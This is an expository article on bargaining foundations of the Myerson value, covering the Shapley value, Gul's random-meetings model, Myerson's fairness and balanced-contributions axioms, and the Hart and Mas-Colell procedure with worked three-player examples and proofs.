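# Bargaining foundations of the Myerson value: the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure on networks

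## Coalitional games, the Shapley value and the search for a bargaining foundation

Cooperative game theory studies how people might divide what they gain by working together. It starts from what each possible group could earn, without specifying who talks to whom or in what order. Non-cooperative game theory starts from the moves open to each person and works out what self-interested players would do. The Myerson value, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, comes from cooperative game theory. It is a rule for dividing gains among players who can cooperate only through a network of links. Because it builds on an older rule, the Shapley value, the search for a bargaining process that leads to the Myerson value begins with whether bargaining could lead to the Shapley value.

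### What groups can earn

A coalitional game with transferable utility consists of a set N of players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to each group of players S, called a coalition. The worth is the amount the coalition's members can secure without outside help and divide among themselves in any way they like. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. Utility is transferable when one member can pass it to another and the giver loses exactly as much as the receiver gains, as with money between people who care only about money.

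Player i's marginal contribution to a group S is v(S∪i) − v(S), the change in the group's worth when i joins. A game is monotone if no marginal contribution is negative. It is superadditive if any two groups S and T with no common member are worth at least as much together as apart, so that v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T). Superadditivity implies monotonicity if no group has a negative worth (Manea 2017, *Cooperative Games*, lecture notes). But a monotone game need not be superadditive. If two people can earn 1 each on their own and still only 1 as a pair, the game is monotone, but the pair earns less than the total of 2 they could earn separately.

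A three-player majority game from Manea's notes will serve as the standard example. Any two or more of the players control one unit of money, so a single player has a worth of 0, while each pair and the full group have a worth of 1. The game is monotone and superadditive, but its core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on, is empty. Each player belongs to two pairs, so in any division of the unit the amounts that the three pairs receive add up to 2, and at least one pair gets no more than 2/3. That pair could do better by leaving the full group and sharing 1.

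### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule that picks a single division in every game, including games with an empty core. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely, and each collects the marginal contribution to the group already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts, or in the words of Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With n players the formula is

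φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S∪i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S without player i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. In every order the contributions add up to v(N), so the Shapley values do too. In the majority game the first arrival adds nothing, the second adds 1 and the third adds nothing. Each player comes second in two of the six orders and so has a Shapley value of 1/3.

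It is also possible to build these numbers up from small groups to large ones. Let φ_i(S) be player i's Shapley value in the game among the members of S alone, let s be their number, and let S\j be the group without j. Then

φ_i(S) = (1/s) [ v(S) − v(S\i) + Σ_{j≠i} φ_i(S\j) ],

where j runs over the other members of S. To see why this gives the same answer as the average over orders, sort the orders by who comes last. With probability 1/s that is player i, who then contributes v(S) − v(S\i). With probability 1/s it is some other player j, and what i contributes then depends only on the order of the players ahead of j. Those players form the group S\j in random order, so i's average contribution among them is φ_i(S\j). The same sorting underlies a recursive algorithm for bankruptcy games in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025).

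In the majority game, the recursion starts with a player alone, who gets 0. In a pair, each player gets (1/2)(1 − 0 + 0) = 1/2. With all three present, the other two can secure the whole unit without player i, so player i's marginal contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, and the value is (1/3)(0 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, gives a less even game, in which three players earn 60 together. Player 1 earns 54 with either of the others, and every other group earns nothing. Player 1 and a partner would split their 54 into 27 each, while players 2 and 3 would have nothing to split. Player 1's Shapley value is therefore (60 − 0 + 27 + 27)/3 = 38, and player 2's is (60 − 54 + 27 + 0)/3 = 11, the same as player 3's. Every term is either a group's worth or what a player would get after someone else had left, which is why the recursion, rather than the average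 over orders, is the useful form for bargaining.

Shapley also proved that his value is the only rule with four properties: it divides exactly v(N), it treats players with identical contributions alike, it gives nothing to a player who never contributes anything, and it is additive, meaning that a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's values in each. Manea calls additivity mathematically convenient but hard to motivate, since people who face two games at once may behave differently from people who face them separately. Someone unconvinced by the axioms may reasonably ask whether players who simply pursued their own interests would ever end up with these payoffs.

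### The Nash programme

In a 1953 paper on two-person games, John Nash derived his solution both from axioms and by modelling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game with definite moves. He wrote of the two approaches that "each helps to justify and clarify the other." Work in this spirit is called the Nash programme. A theorist takes a cooperative solution, such as the Shapley value, and looks for rules of play (who may make an offer, who has to agree, what follows a refusal) whose equilibrium payoffs are those the solution prescribes.

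Stated that loosely, the task is far too easy. In *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, Bergin and Duggan prove that for any solution, and any game with at least three players, one can write down rules whose equilibrium payoffs are exactly those the solution allows. Each player names one of the payoff lists that the solution allows. If all of them, or all but one, name the same list, they receive those payoffs. Otherwise they receive some other list that the solution allows. The Shapley value allows only one list, so the players have nothing to choose and always get their Shapley values. Bergin and Duggan's point is that a result in the Nash programme is only as interesting as its rules are believable, and they do not offer these rules as a serious model of bargaining. Serrano is uneasy even about the usual phrase "non-cooperative foundations". He thinks the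 axioms have a better claim to be called foundations, because a foundation ought to be robust and a particular set of bargaining rules often is not.

A bargaining foundation also differs from implementation in mechanism design, where a planner who does not know people's preferences must choose one set of rules that produces the desired outcome whatever those preferences are. The rules in the Nash programme usually refer to v itself. For instance, if a player may propose any division of v(S), whoever enforces that rule must know v(S) to judge whether an offer is allowed. The players may well know v(S), but a planner may not. Serrano (2020) grants that such procedures are of no direct use to a planner without this information, but adds that theorists can adapt many of them. Offers might, for example, concern physical goods that the group's members own instead of amounts of utility. Bergin and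 Duggan accept this only for economies with private goods. Where outsiders can affect what a group achieves, as with pollution, there may be no fixed list of physical outcomes that corresponds to the group's worth.

### Subgame perfect and stationary equilibrium

Nearly all the results in this field rely on two refinements of equilibrium, which a simple example can introduce. Two players have 1 to divide. Player 1 makes an offer, player 2 accepts or refuses it, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. Suppose player 2 plans to refuse anything below 0.60. Player 1 then does best to offer 0.60, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But player 2's threat is not credible, because carrying it out after an offer of 0.30 would mean giving up 0.30.

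A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out. Its strategies must be optimal from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Player 2 then accepts any positive offer, and player 1 offers nothing and keeps the whole unit. (Player 2, who is indifferent at zero, accepts.)

Now suppose bargaining continues after a refusal. One period passes, a coin toss decides who proposes next, and both players discount the future, so that 1 received a period later is worth δ < 1 today. The game may never end, and a strategy could depend on its whole history. For example, a player might hold out for more today because of a low offer ten rounds ago. Stationary strategies depend only on who is still bargaining, who proposes and what the current offer is. A stationary subgame perfect equilibrium consists of stationary strategies that are optimal after every history.

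By symmetry, each player expects the same amount u at the start of any period. A responder who refuses expects a payoff worth δu, so the proposer offers δu and keeps 1 − δu. Since each player proposes half the time, u = (1/2)(1 − δu) + (1/2)δu = 1/2. The proposer therefore gets 1 − δ/2 and the responder δ/2, and the difference between these shares goes to zero as δ approaches 1.

With only two players, stationarity may be a mild assumption. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, where two players alternate offers, subgame perfection alone leaves a single outcome. Serrano notes that with three or more players who each hold a veto, a great many divisions can be equilibrium outcomes, because the players can reward and punish one another for past conduct. Stationarity excludes those equilibria by assumption.

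### Gul's random meetings

*Bargaining Foundations of Shapley Value* (Gul, 1989) presents one of the earlier bargaining models that yield the Shapley value. Each player starts with a resource. In every period, two of the remaining players meet at random, and a coin toss decides which of them may offer to buy the other out. If the responder accepts, the proposer pays and takes over everything the responder owned, and the responder leaves. If the responder refuses, both stay in the market. The owner of a bundle M earns (1 − δ)v(M) per period, so a bundle held forever is worth v(M). Play continues until one player owns everything.

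In the majority game, for example, once one player has bought out another, the buyer controls the whole unit and the third player has nothing of value to sell. The first purchase is therefore worth 1 to the buyer and leaves the third player with 0. Let u be each player's expected payoff before any purchase. A responder who refuses can expect δu, so the proposer pays δu and keeps 1 − δu. In any period a player is equally likely to be the proposer, the responder or the one left out, so u = (1/3)(1 − δu) + (1/3)δu + 0 = 1/3, which is the Shapley value. This result holds for every δ in the majority game, but in general the payoffs only approach the Shapley value as δ goes to 1, that is, as the players become very patient or meet very often.

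The original condition in Gul's theorem was wrong. He stated the result for efficient stationary equilibria, in which the players' total payoff is as large as possible, and assumed that efficiency requires every meeting to end in a sale. His games are strictly superadditive (any two separate groups earn strictly more together than apart), so a missed sale seemed wasteful. Hart and Levy (1997), in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement*, found a counterexample with eight players. Two own a factory each, and the other six each own one unit of raw material, which either factory can turn into a value of 1. If the two factory owners meet in the first round (probability 1/28), total earnings are higher when they do not merge, because the owners of raw material then have a better chance of meeting a factory owner soon. A slight adjustment makes the example strictly superadditive without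 changing this result.

The factory owners, however, have an interest in a sale, because each has a Shapley value of 1 separately, while a single owner of both factories has a Shapley value of 3. A sale may therefore benefit the two players who meet even when it lowers the total, so efficiency is the wrong condition to assume. Hart and Levy concluded that the theorem should refer to stationary subgame perfect equilibria in which every meeting ends in agreement. Gul replied in 1999 that efficiency does entail agreement in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group grows. The majority game is not convex, since a newcomer adds 1 to a single player and nothing to a pair.

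An equilibrium with agreement at every meeting exists if the game is strictly superadditive and satisfies Gul's condition of value-additivity. This condition applies to the reduced games, in which each owner of a bundle counts as one player, and requires that whenever two owners merge, the Shapley value of the merged bundle is at least the sum of the two separate ones. But McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, point out that other stationary equilibria, with different payoffs, may also exist. They add a deadline to Gul's game, pay out the worths only at the end, and solve the game backwards from the last period. They impose the stronger condition that no merger may raise the Shapley value of an owner who takes no part in it. Under that condition, the payoffs in every subgame perfect equilibrium, stationary or not, are close to the Shapley value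 when the deadline is far enough away. The majority game meets this condition, since a merger of two players lowers the third player's Shapley value from 1/3 to 0.

Gul showed that the outcome depends heavily on the bargaining rules. When he changed the model to allow partnerships, the players no longer received their Shapley values. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) replaced the chain of pairwise sales with a single offer to everyone still present, and its result for transferable utility requires only a monotone game and stationary strategies.

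## The Myerson value and the two threats behind it

In Gul's market any two players may meet, and the Shapley value uses the worth of every group, even if its members have no contact with one another. But two firms may have no contract, and two political parties may refuse to talk except through a third. Myerson's rule keeps the worths v(S) and adds a network that determines which groups can secure their worth.

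### A game restricted by a network

A network g is a set of links between pairs of players. A path is a sequence of players in which each has a link to the next, and a component is a largest group whose members can all reach one another along paths. A player without links is a component of one. For a group S, g|S is the part of the network among the members of S, so a path through an outsider does not count. The graph-restricted game v^g gives each group the sum of what its components can earn separately:

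v^g(S) = Σ v(C), where C runs over the components of g|S.

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of v^g.

In the majority game, any two of three players control one unit of money. If the only links are 1–2 and 2–3, the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} are still worth 1, and so is the full group, since players 1 and 3 can deal with each other through player 2. Without player 2, the pair {1,3} splits into two single players, so v^g({1,3}) = 0 + 0 = 0. Player 1 therefore contributes 1 only when player 2 alone has already arrived, which happens in one order out of six, and the same is true of player 3. Player 2 contributes 1 in the four orders in which another player comes first. The Myerson value is therefore (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). In the complete network, where every pair has a link, v^g is the same as v and each player gets the Shapley value of 1/3. The payoffs on these and some smaller networks are as follows.

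| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The game on the path has the same worths as a market example in Osborne and Rubinstein's *Stable Sets, Bargaining Set, and Shapley Value* (1994), where a seller owns one unit of a good that each of two buyers values at 1. The seller corresponds to player 2 and has a Shapley value of 2/3. The core contains only the division that gives the seller everything, because if one buyer received anything, the seller and the other buyer could do better by trading without that buyer. Removing a link from the majority game thus changes the core from empty to a single division that gives the two end players nothing, while the Myerson value gives them 1/6 each. We cannot determine from the definitions alone which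 is closer to what an end player could negotiate.

### Cutting one link

An allocation rule X gives each player i a payoff X_i(g) in every network g. Myerson proved in 1977 that the Myerson value is the only allocation rule with two properties. Component efficiency requires each component to divide exactly its own worth. Fairness requires a link to change the payoffs of its two ends by the same amount. If g − ij is the network without the link between i and j, then

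X_i(g) − X_i(g − ij) = X_j(g) − X_j(g − ij).

These two conditions determine the payoffs in the path example without any averaging over orders. With no links, component efficiency gives everyone 0. With link 1–2 alone, players 1 and 2 share 1 and must gain equally, so they get 1/2 each. On the path, let the payoffs be x₁, x₂ and x₃. Cutting link 2–3 would leave player 2 with 1/2 and player 3 with 0, so x₂ − 1/2 = x₃ by fairness. Similarly, cutting link 1–2 gives x₂ − 1/2 = x₁. The three payoffs add up to 1, so x₂ = 2/3 and the other two are 1/6. Losing link 2–3 therefore lowers the payoffs of players 2 and 3 by 1/6 each. It also raises player 1's payoff by 1/3, which fairness does not restrict because player 1 is not at either end of the link.

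Removing the link between players 1 and 3 also changes their payoffs equally in Serrano's game, so the equality does not depend on the symmetry of the majority game. In Serrano's game, player 1 earns 54 with either of the others, all three together earn 60, and the Shapley value is (38, 11, 11). Without link 1–3, players 1 and 3 can no longer earn 54 as a pair. The recursion for the Shapley value then gives player 1 (60 − 0 + 27 + 0)/3 = 29, player 2 the same and player 3 (60 − 54 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2. Players 1 and 3 each lose 9, and player 2 gains 18 by becoming the only intermediary.

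The proof of uniqueness is an induction on the number of links. Suppose two different rules, X and Y, satisfied both conditions, and let g be a network with the fewest links on which they disagree. For any link ij in g, the two rules agree on the smaller network g − ij. Fairness says that the difference between the payoffs of i and j is the same in g as in g − ij, so it must be the same under both rules:

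X_i(g) − X_j(g) = Y_i(g) − Y_j(g).

Rearranging gives X_i(g) − Y_i(g) = X_j(g) − Y_j(g), so the two players joined by any link have the same gap between their payoffs under X and under Y. Paths of links connect all the players in a component, so they all have the same gap. Component efficiency fixes the component's total payoff, so the gaps sum to zero. Each gap is therefore zero, and the two rules agree.

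This shows that at most one rule can work, but not that one exists, because a network with a cycle gives more equations than unknowns. Huettner (2026) explains in *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities* that, for conditions of this type, a component of k players needs only k equations, one from component efficiency and k − 1 from a spanning tree, which is a set of links just sufficient to connect everyone. The complete network on three players has three links, so it gives four equations for three payoffs.

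The Shapley value of v^g satisfies them all. It is component efficient because a player's marginal contribution depends only on which members of the player's own component have already arrived, so in every order the contributions within a component C add up to v(C). It is also fair. Cutting link ij changes a group's worth only if the group contains both i and j, so the game v^g − v^(g−ij) gives a worth of zero to every group that lacks i or j. Players i and j therefore make identical contributions in this difference game and have the same Shapley value in it. By additivity, that value is what each gains from the link, so they gain equally.

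"Fairness" here means equal gains from a link, which can go with very unequal payoffs, as the path shows. Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, calls the condition "equal bargaining power" but argues that this name is misleading too. Suppose player 2 could earn 1 with either player 1 or player 3, but only link 1–2 exists. The condition gives players 1 and 2 half each, even though player 2 has another possible partner and player 1 has none. Jackson has a related objection to the value on the path. Player 2 gets 2/3 whether players 1 and 3 could earn nothing together or could earn the whole unit if only they had a link. If the players can still change the network, he thinks, the three should get equal payoffs in the majority game, since any of them could have been the one in the middle. Both objections seem much weaker when the links are fixed before bargaining starts, because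 someone player 2 cannot reach is then no real alternative. (Jackson also works with a richer model, in which the worth itself depends on the links.)

### Losing a player and all the player's links

A player who wants more need not stop at one link. Myerson (1980), in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, considered players who threaten to withdraw from all their dealings at once. Let g − j be the network after player j has lost every link. The difference X_i(g) − X_i(g − j) is what Myerson calls j's contribution to i, and a rule has balanced contributions if, for every pair of players,

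X_i(g) − X_i(g − j) = X_j(g) − X_j(g − i).

Myerson proved that balanced contributions and component efficiency again determine the Myerson value uniquely. His setting was more general, allowing meetings of more than two players and not requiring transferable utility. The same induction gives uniqueness, because g − i and g − j have fewer links than g whenever i and j are linked. Huettner points out that requiring balanced contributions only for linked pairs is enough. In a game with a fixed worth for each group, the condition then holds automatically for unlinked pairs.

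Players 1 and 3 on the path are such a pair. Without player 3, players 1 and 2 would each get 1/2, so player 3's presence lowers player 1's payoff by 1/3, from 1/2 to 1/6. Player 1's presence lowers player 3's payoff by the same amount, although no link joins them and fairness does not compare them directly. The contributions between players 2 and 3 are positive. Player 3's presence raises player 2's payoff from 1/2 to 2/3, and player 2's presence raises player 3's payoff from 0 to 1/6, so each gains 1/6.

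On the complete network, the two threats can have opposite effects on player 1. If players 1 and 3 cut their link, player 2 becomes the intermediary and players 1 and 3 each fall from 1/3 to 1/6. If player 3 withdraws altogether, player 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Myerson's paper makes the general point that in a superadditive game an extra link never hurts the players it connects, while one player's contribution to another can be negative. In Serrano's game on the complete network, both threats would cause a loss. Players 1 and 3 would each lose 9 if they cut their link, and each would lose 11 if the other withdrew altogether (from 38 to 27 for player 1, and from 11 to 0 for player 3).

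The two threats lead to the same rule because balanced contributions imply fairness. Suppose a rule has balanced contributions, and apply the condition to players i and j in both g and g − ij. A player who withdraws loses all their links, including ij, so the network left after either player withdraws is the same in both cases. The difference between the payoffs of i and j must then also be the same in g and g − ij, which is the fairness condition. This argument needs balanced contributions to hold for unlinked pairs too, since i and j are not linked in g − ij. Huettner shows that fairness and balanced contributions lead to different rules when a component's worth can depend on links elsewhere in the network.

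It remains to see that the Myerson value does have balanced contributions. For everyone else, a player with no links might as well have left the game, because groups without that player are worth the same either way. The question is therefore how much player j's presence adds to player i's Shapley value. Myerson writes this amount as a weighted sum, over the groups S that contain both players, of terms that in the present notation are

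v^g(S) − v^g(S\i) − v^g(S\j) + v^g(S\{i,j}).

Swapping i and j leaves every term unchanged, and so player i's presence adds the same amount to player j's value.

### Objections and counterobjections

Osborne and Rubinstein present balanced contributions as the result of an argument between two players over a proposed division. Player i might object by demanding more from player j and threatening to leave, which would reduce j's payoff to what the rule gives j in the game without i. Player j has a counterobjection if j's own departure would reduce i's payoff by at least as much. If excluding j would raise i's payoff, i might instead threaten to persuade the others to exclude j. Player j then has a counterobjection if excluding i would raise j's payoff by at least as much. Every objection has a counterobjection exactly when contributions balance. The payoffs in the smaller games must come from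 the same rule, so a player cannot win the argument by assuming a favourable division after someone leaves.

Suppose somebody proposes an equal division on the path. Player 2 can object that player 3 would fall from 1/3 to 0 if player 2 left. Player 3 has no good reply, because player 2 would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 if player 3 left. At (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), players 2 and 3 would each lose 1/6 if the other left, so player 3 can answer the objection. Player 1 could also threaten to have player 3 excluded and so gain 1/3, but player 3 can make the same threat against player 1.

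It is harder to believe that anyone would carry out these threats. Player 2 would have to give up 2/3 to reduce player 3's payoff by 1/6. An exclusion needs player 2's agreement, which would lower player 2's payoff from 2/3 to 1/2. Subgame perfection rules out threats like these, just as it rules out a responder's plan to refuse 0.30 and get nothing. The objections make balanced contributions easier to understand as a standard for judging a division, but they do not explain how self-interested players would reach a division that meets it.

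### The value as a measure of bargaining power

In 1980, Myerson treated the players' meetings as "black boxes" and assumed only that their results would be fair, because he thought explicit models of negotiation were "hard to construct without being ad hoc". He also acknowledged that equal gains require comparing one person's utility with another's, which the theory of individual decisions gives no way to do.

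Economists and political scientists nevertheless use the value to predict what people will get from bargaining. In a 1988 model by Robert Aumann and Myerson, players choose which links to form and then receive their Myerson values. If links are permanent and the players look ahead, they may stop after forming a single link in the majority game. Once players 1 and 2 link, they have 1/2 each. Player 2 could link with player 3 and have 2/3, but players 1 and 3 would then want to link, which would leave player 2 with 1/3. Aumann and Myerson asked whether players in a voting game could settle on a network that connects them all but lacks some links. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, found a weighted majority game in which they do.

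A recent application concerns parties that hope to form a government. In the standard model of elections, which goes back to Downs (1957), parties choose policy positions to win as many votes as possible. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (Kishishita, 2026) replaces this goal with maximising their Myerson value. Positions lie between 0 and 1, and voters are spread evenly over this range. Each votes for the nearest party, and seats are proportional to votes. Two parties have a link if their positions are at most d apart, where d is less than 1/2. A group's worth is its chance of forming a government, which is 1 with more than half the seats, 1/2 with exactly half and 0 with fewer.

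With three parties, Kishishita looks at equilibria in which one party is at the median voter's position, 1/2, and the other two are equally far from it on either side. If the outer parties are at most d apart, every pair of parties is linked and has a majority, so each party gets 1/3. No party can improve its share by moving, because the other two are still linked and have a majority. If the outer parties are too far apart to be linked but are both within d of the centre party, they are the ends of a path, and each gets at most 1/6. Either could move to the centre and get 1/3. So in equilibrium the outer parties are never more than d apart, and they are closer to the median when d is small.

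The four-party result is similar. Parties that only want votes would form two pairs, at 1/4 and 3/4. At those positions in Kishishita's model, each pair would have half the seats and no link to the other pair, and each party would get 1/4. A party that moved slightly towards the centre would give its pair a majority and raise its own payoff to 1/2. In the only symmetric equilibrium, two parties are at (1 − d)/2 and two at (1 + d)/2. Perhaps surprisingly, parties in this model move closer together when they are less able to talk across their differences.

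Kishishita does not specify how the parties bargain, and counts this as an advantage of the Myerson value over non-cooperative models, which need definite bargaining rules. That seems reasonable for the three-party result, which needs only that a party without links gets nothing, that two parties who form a majority by themselves share its worth, and that an end party does worse than a party in a fully linked trio. Many ways of dividing the gains would satisfy these conditions. But the size of a centre party's advantage depends on which one is used. The Myerson value gives the party in the middle of the path 2/3, whereas the core gives it everything. A researcher who wants to rely on the 2/3 needs some account of the bargaining behind it.

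A bargaining foundation for the Myerson value could have players negotiate link by link, as in *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value*, or it could involve the loss of whole players, which is closer to balanced contributions. In *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) describe balanced contributions as a statement about fairness, unlike additivity. They also observe that conditions of this sort, which relate a game to the smaller games that remain when players leave, underlie several non-cooperative foundations of the Shapley value, including those of Gul and of McQuillin and Sugden.

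## The Hart and Mas-Colell procedure and its equilibrium

In the procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell, the group can lose a player after a refusal, along with everything that player could have contributed. Serrano traces the procedure to a simpler one that Mas-Colell published in 1988. The rules refer only to the worths v(S), so they can also apply to a graph-restricted game.

### The rules

Bargaining takes place in rounds. Each round has an active set S, which at first contains all players. Each of the s members of S has probability 1/s of becoming the proposer. The proposer names a payoff for every member of S, with a total of at most v(S). The other members then accept or reject the proposal in a fixed order. If they all accept, everyone in S receives the proposed payoff and the game ends.

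If any player refuses an offer, it fails. With probability ρ, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1, the same active set bargains again and the proposer is drawn again. With probability 1 − ρ, the proposer, i, leaves for good with a payoff of 0, and the remaining players, S\i, continue under the same rules. If only one player remains, that player receives what he or she can earn alone. Players do not discount the future, so a refusal is harmful only because the proposer may leave.

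It matters that the responders answer in turn. If two or more voted simultaneously, they could all refuse even a very generous offer, because no single player could save it by accepting instead. When they answer in turn, the last responder knows that the offer depends on their answer, and the earlier responders can predict that answer.

### Two players

Suppose that two players can share 1, neither can earn anything alone, and ρ = 0.9. By symmetry, each expects 0.5 before the proposer is drawn. A responder who refuses has a 0.9 chance of facing a new draw and a 0.1 chance of ending up alone with nothing, so refusing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. The proposer offers 0.45 and keeps 0.55. An offer that the responder would refuse is worth only 0.45 to the proposer, for the same reason.

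These are also the shares in the earlier two-player model with discounting when δ = 0.9. The two models differ once a player can earn something alone. If player 1 could earn 0.4 alone, the Shapley value would be 0.7 for player 1 and 0.3 for player 2. Suppose the players expect these amounts. When player 1 proposes, player 2 would get 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.27 by refusing, so player 1 offers 0.27 and keeps 0.73. When player 2 proposes, player 1 would get 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67 by refusing, which leaves 0.33 for player 2. Player 1's average is (0.73 + 0.67)/2 = 0.7 and player 2's is 0.3, as they expected. In the model with discounting, player 1 would never be alone, so the 0.4 would not affect the shares.

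### The equilibrium offers

The same reasoning works for any number of players. Let a_j(S) be the payoff that player j expects when S is the active set and chance has not yet picked the proposer. Stationary strategies ignore past offers, so this amount is the same in every round with the same active set. If player i proposes and someone refuses, player j can expect

ρ a_j(S) + (1 − ρ) a_j(S\i).

The first term covers the case in which player i stays, and the second the case in which player i leaves. Player j accepts more than this and refuses less, so the proposer offers each responder exactly this amount and keeps the rest. (This assumes that the proposer wants the offer to succeed, which still needs a proof.)

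If every offer succeeds, the members of an active set always share its full worth. The amounts a_j(S) for everyone except i then add up to v(S) − a_i(S), and the amounts a_j(S\i) add up to v(S\i). Subtracting the offers from v(S) leaves the proposer with

v(S) − ρ [v(S) − a_i(S)] − (1 − ρ) v(S\i) = ρ a_i(S) + (1 − ρ) [v(S) − v(S\i)].

Proposer i's payoff is thus a weighted average of the amount i expected before the draw and i's marginal contribution to the other active players.

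It remains to average over the possible proposers. Player i proposes with probability 1/s and keeps the amount above. Each other player j also proposes with probability 1/s, and then offers i the amount ρ a_i(S) + (1 − ρ) a_i(S\j). The term ρ a_i(S) appears whoever proposes, so

a_i(S) = ρ a_i(S) + (1 − ρ) (1/s) [ v(S) − v(S\i) + Σ_{j≠i} a_i(S\j) ].

Moving ρ a_i(S) to the left gives (1 − ρ) a_i(S). Both sides now contain the factor 1 − ρ, which is not zero, and dividing by it gives

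a_i(S) = (1/s) [ v(S) − v(S\i) + Σ_{j≠i} a_i(S\j) ].

This is the recursion for the Shapley value. A player alone gets v({i}) in both cases, so a_i(S) = φ_i(S) for every active set S and every ρ.

When ρ = 0, the draws of proposers correspond closely to the random orders in Shapley's definition. The proposer is like the last player to arrive and receives a marginal contribution, while each of the others receives what they would get in the group without the proposer.

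### Why no player can do better

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014), in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*, prove the result by induction on the number of active players. They also allow for discounting, and a discount factor of 1 gives Hart and Mas-Colell's case. They must show that the proposer has no better offer to make and does not gain from a refusal.

A single active player has no choice to make. Suppose the result holds for all active sets smaller than S, so that after an exit the remaining players expect their Shapley values in the smaller game. Take any stationary subgame perfect equilibrium, and let c_j be player j's expected payoff in it when S is active. These payoffs add up to at most v(S), because in a monotone game no smaller group has a higher worth, and players who leave get nothing. We cannot yet rule out that they add up to less, because some offers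 might fail.

An offer by player i can succeed only if it gives each responder j at least ρ c_j + (1 − ρ) φ_j(S\i). The most that i can keep from a successful offer is therefore

d_i = v(S) − ρ Σ_{j≠i} c_j − (1 − ρ) v(S\i).

If the offer fails, player i can expect only ρ c_i, since leaving pays 0. The difference between the two is

d_i − ρ c_i = ρ [ v(S) − Σ_j c_j ] + (1 − ρ) [ v(S) − v(S\i) ],

where the sum now includes player i. The first bracket is not negative because the expected payoffs cannot exceed v(S) in total, and the second is not negative because the game is monotone. So a refusal is never better for the proposer than the cheapest acceptable offer.

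If the proposer strictly prefers success, the responders must accept this lowest offer even though they are indifferent. Otherwise the proposer would have to add a little to persuade them, but half of any addition would also be enough, so there would be no best offer and hence no equilibrium. If the proposer is indifferent too, everyone expects the same payoff whether the proposal succeeds or fails. In both cases, the payoffs are the same as if the lowest offer had been accepted. They add up to v(S), and averaging over proposers gives the Shapley value as before.

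This may also explain a remark by Vidal-Puga (2003), in *A bargaining approach to the consistent value for NTU games*, that Hart and Mas-Colell need no rule for breaking ties. His own extension, in which players belong to blocs that bargain with one another, needs such a rule, so he assumes that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer the game to end quickly.

The converse is easier to check. If everyone else follows these strategies, a responder who refuses expects exactly what the proposer offered, and a proposer cannot gain by changing the offer, whether it is accepted or refused. Each refusal removes someone with probability 1 − ρ, so a player cannot put off the outcome indefinitely. With ρ = 0.9, for example, the same active set survives fifty refusals with a probability of only about 0.005. A player who cannot gain at any single step therefore cannot gain from a longer plan, such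 as a series of refusals.

The proof uses stationarity when it gives player j the same c_j after every refused offer. Krishna and Serrano (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria of a Model of N-Person Noncooperative Bargaining*, found that without that assumption the set of possible payoffs depends on ρ.

### Monotonicity and the payoff from leaving

An example shows why the game must be monotone. Suppose player 1 can earn 1 alone, player 2 can earn nothing alone, and the two together earn only 0.4 because player 2 hinders player 1. The Shapley value is 0.7 for player 1 and −0.3 for player 2. But player 2 can guarantee at least 0 by refusing every negative payoff and never proposing one, so the bargaining game cannot produce the Shapley value here.

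A monotone game can still produce a wasteful agreement. In the earlier example, two people can earn 1 each alone but only 1 as a pair. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, which is also their expected payoff from the procedure. At ρ = 0.9, the responder would get 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 by refusing, so the proposer keeps 0.45. The proposer would prefer to leave and earn 1 alone, but the rules give 0 to a proposer who leaves.

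Vidal-Puga points out that the zero payoff from leaving can be replaced with another payoff if the monotonicity condition changes to match. This payoff affects only whether the proposer wants the offer to succeed. It does not appear in the offers to responders, which depend only on what they could get if the proposer left. If a departing player could earn v({i}), for instance, a refusal would be worth ρ a_i(S) + (1 − ρ) v({i}) to the proposer. The argument then needs each player's marginal contribution to be at least v({i}), which is true in every superadditive game. It is false in the wasteful example, where each player adds nothing to the other. Both players would then make offers that were sure to fail, until one of them left and each earned 1.

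### Who gains from making the offer

Serrano shows the offers when ρ = 0 with his three-player game. All three players earn 60 together, and player 1 earns 54 with either of the others. If player 1's offer fails, players 2 and 3 have nothing to share, so player 1 takes all 60. If player 2's offer fails, players 1 and 3 expect 27 each from their pair, so player 2 has to offer them that much and keeps 6. The same formulas give the offers at higher values of ρ. Each list below gives the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

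| ρ | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Player 3 proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 0, 0 | 27, 6, 27 | 27, 27, 6 | 38, 11, 11 |
| 0.5 | 49, 5.5, 5.5 | 32.5, 8.5, 19 | 32.5, 19, 8.5 | 38, 11, 11 |
| 0.9 | 40.2, 9.9, 9.9 | 36.9, 10.5, 12.6 | 36.9, 12.6, 10.5 | 38, 11, 11 |
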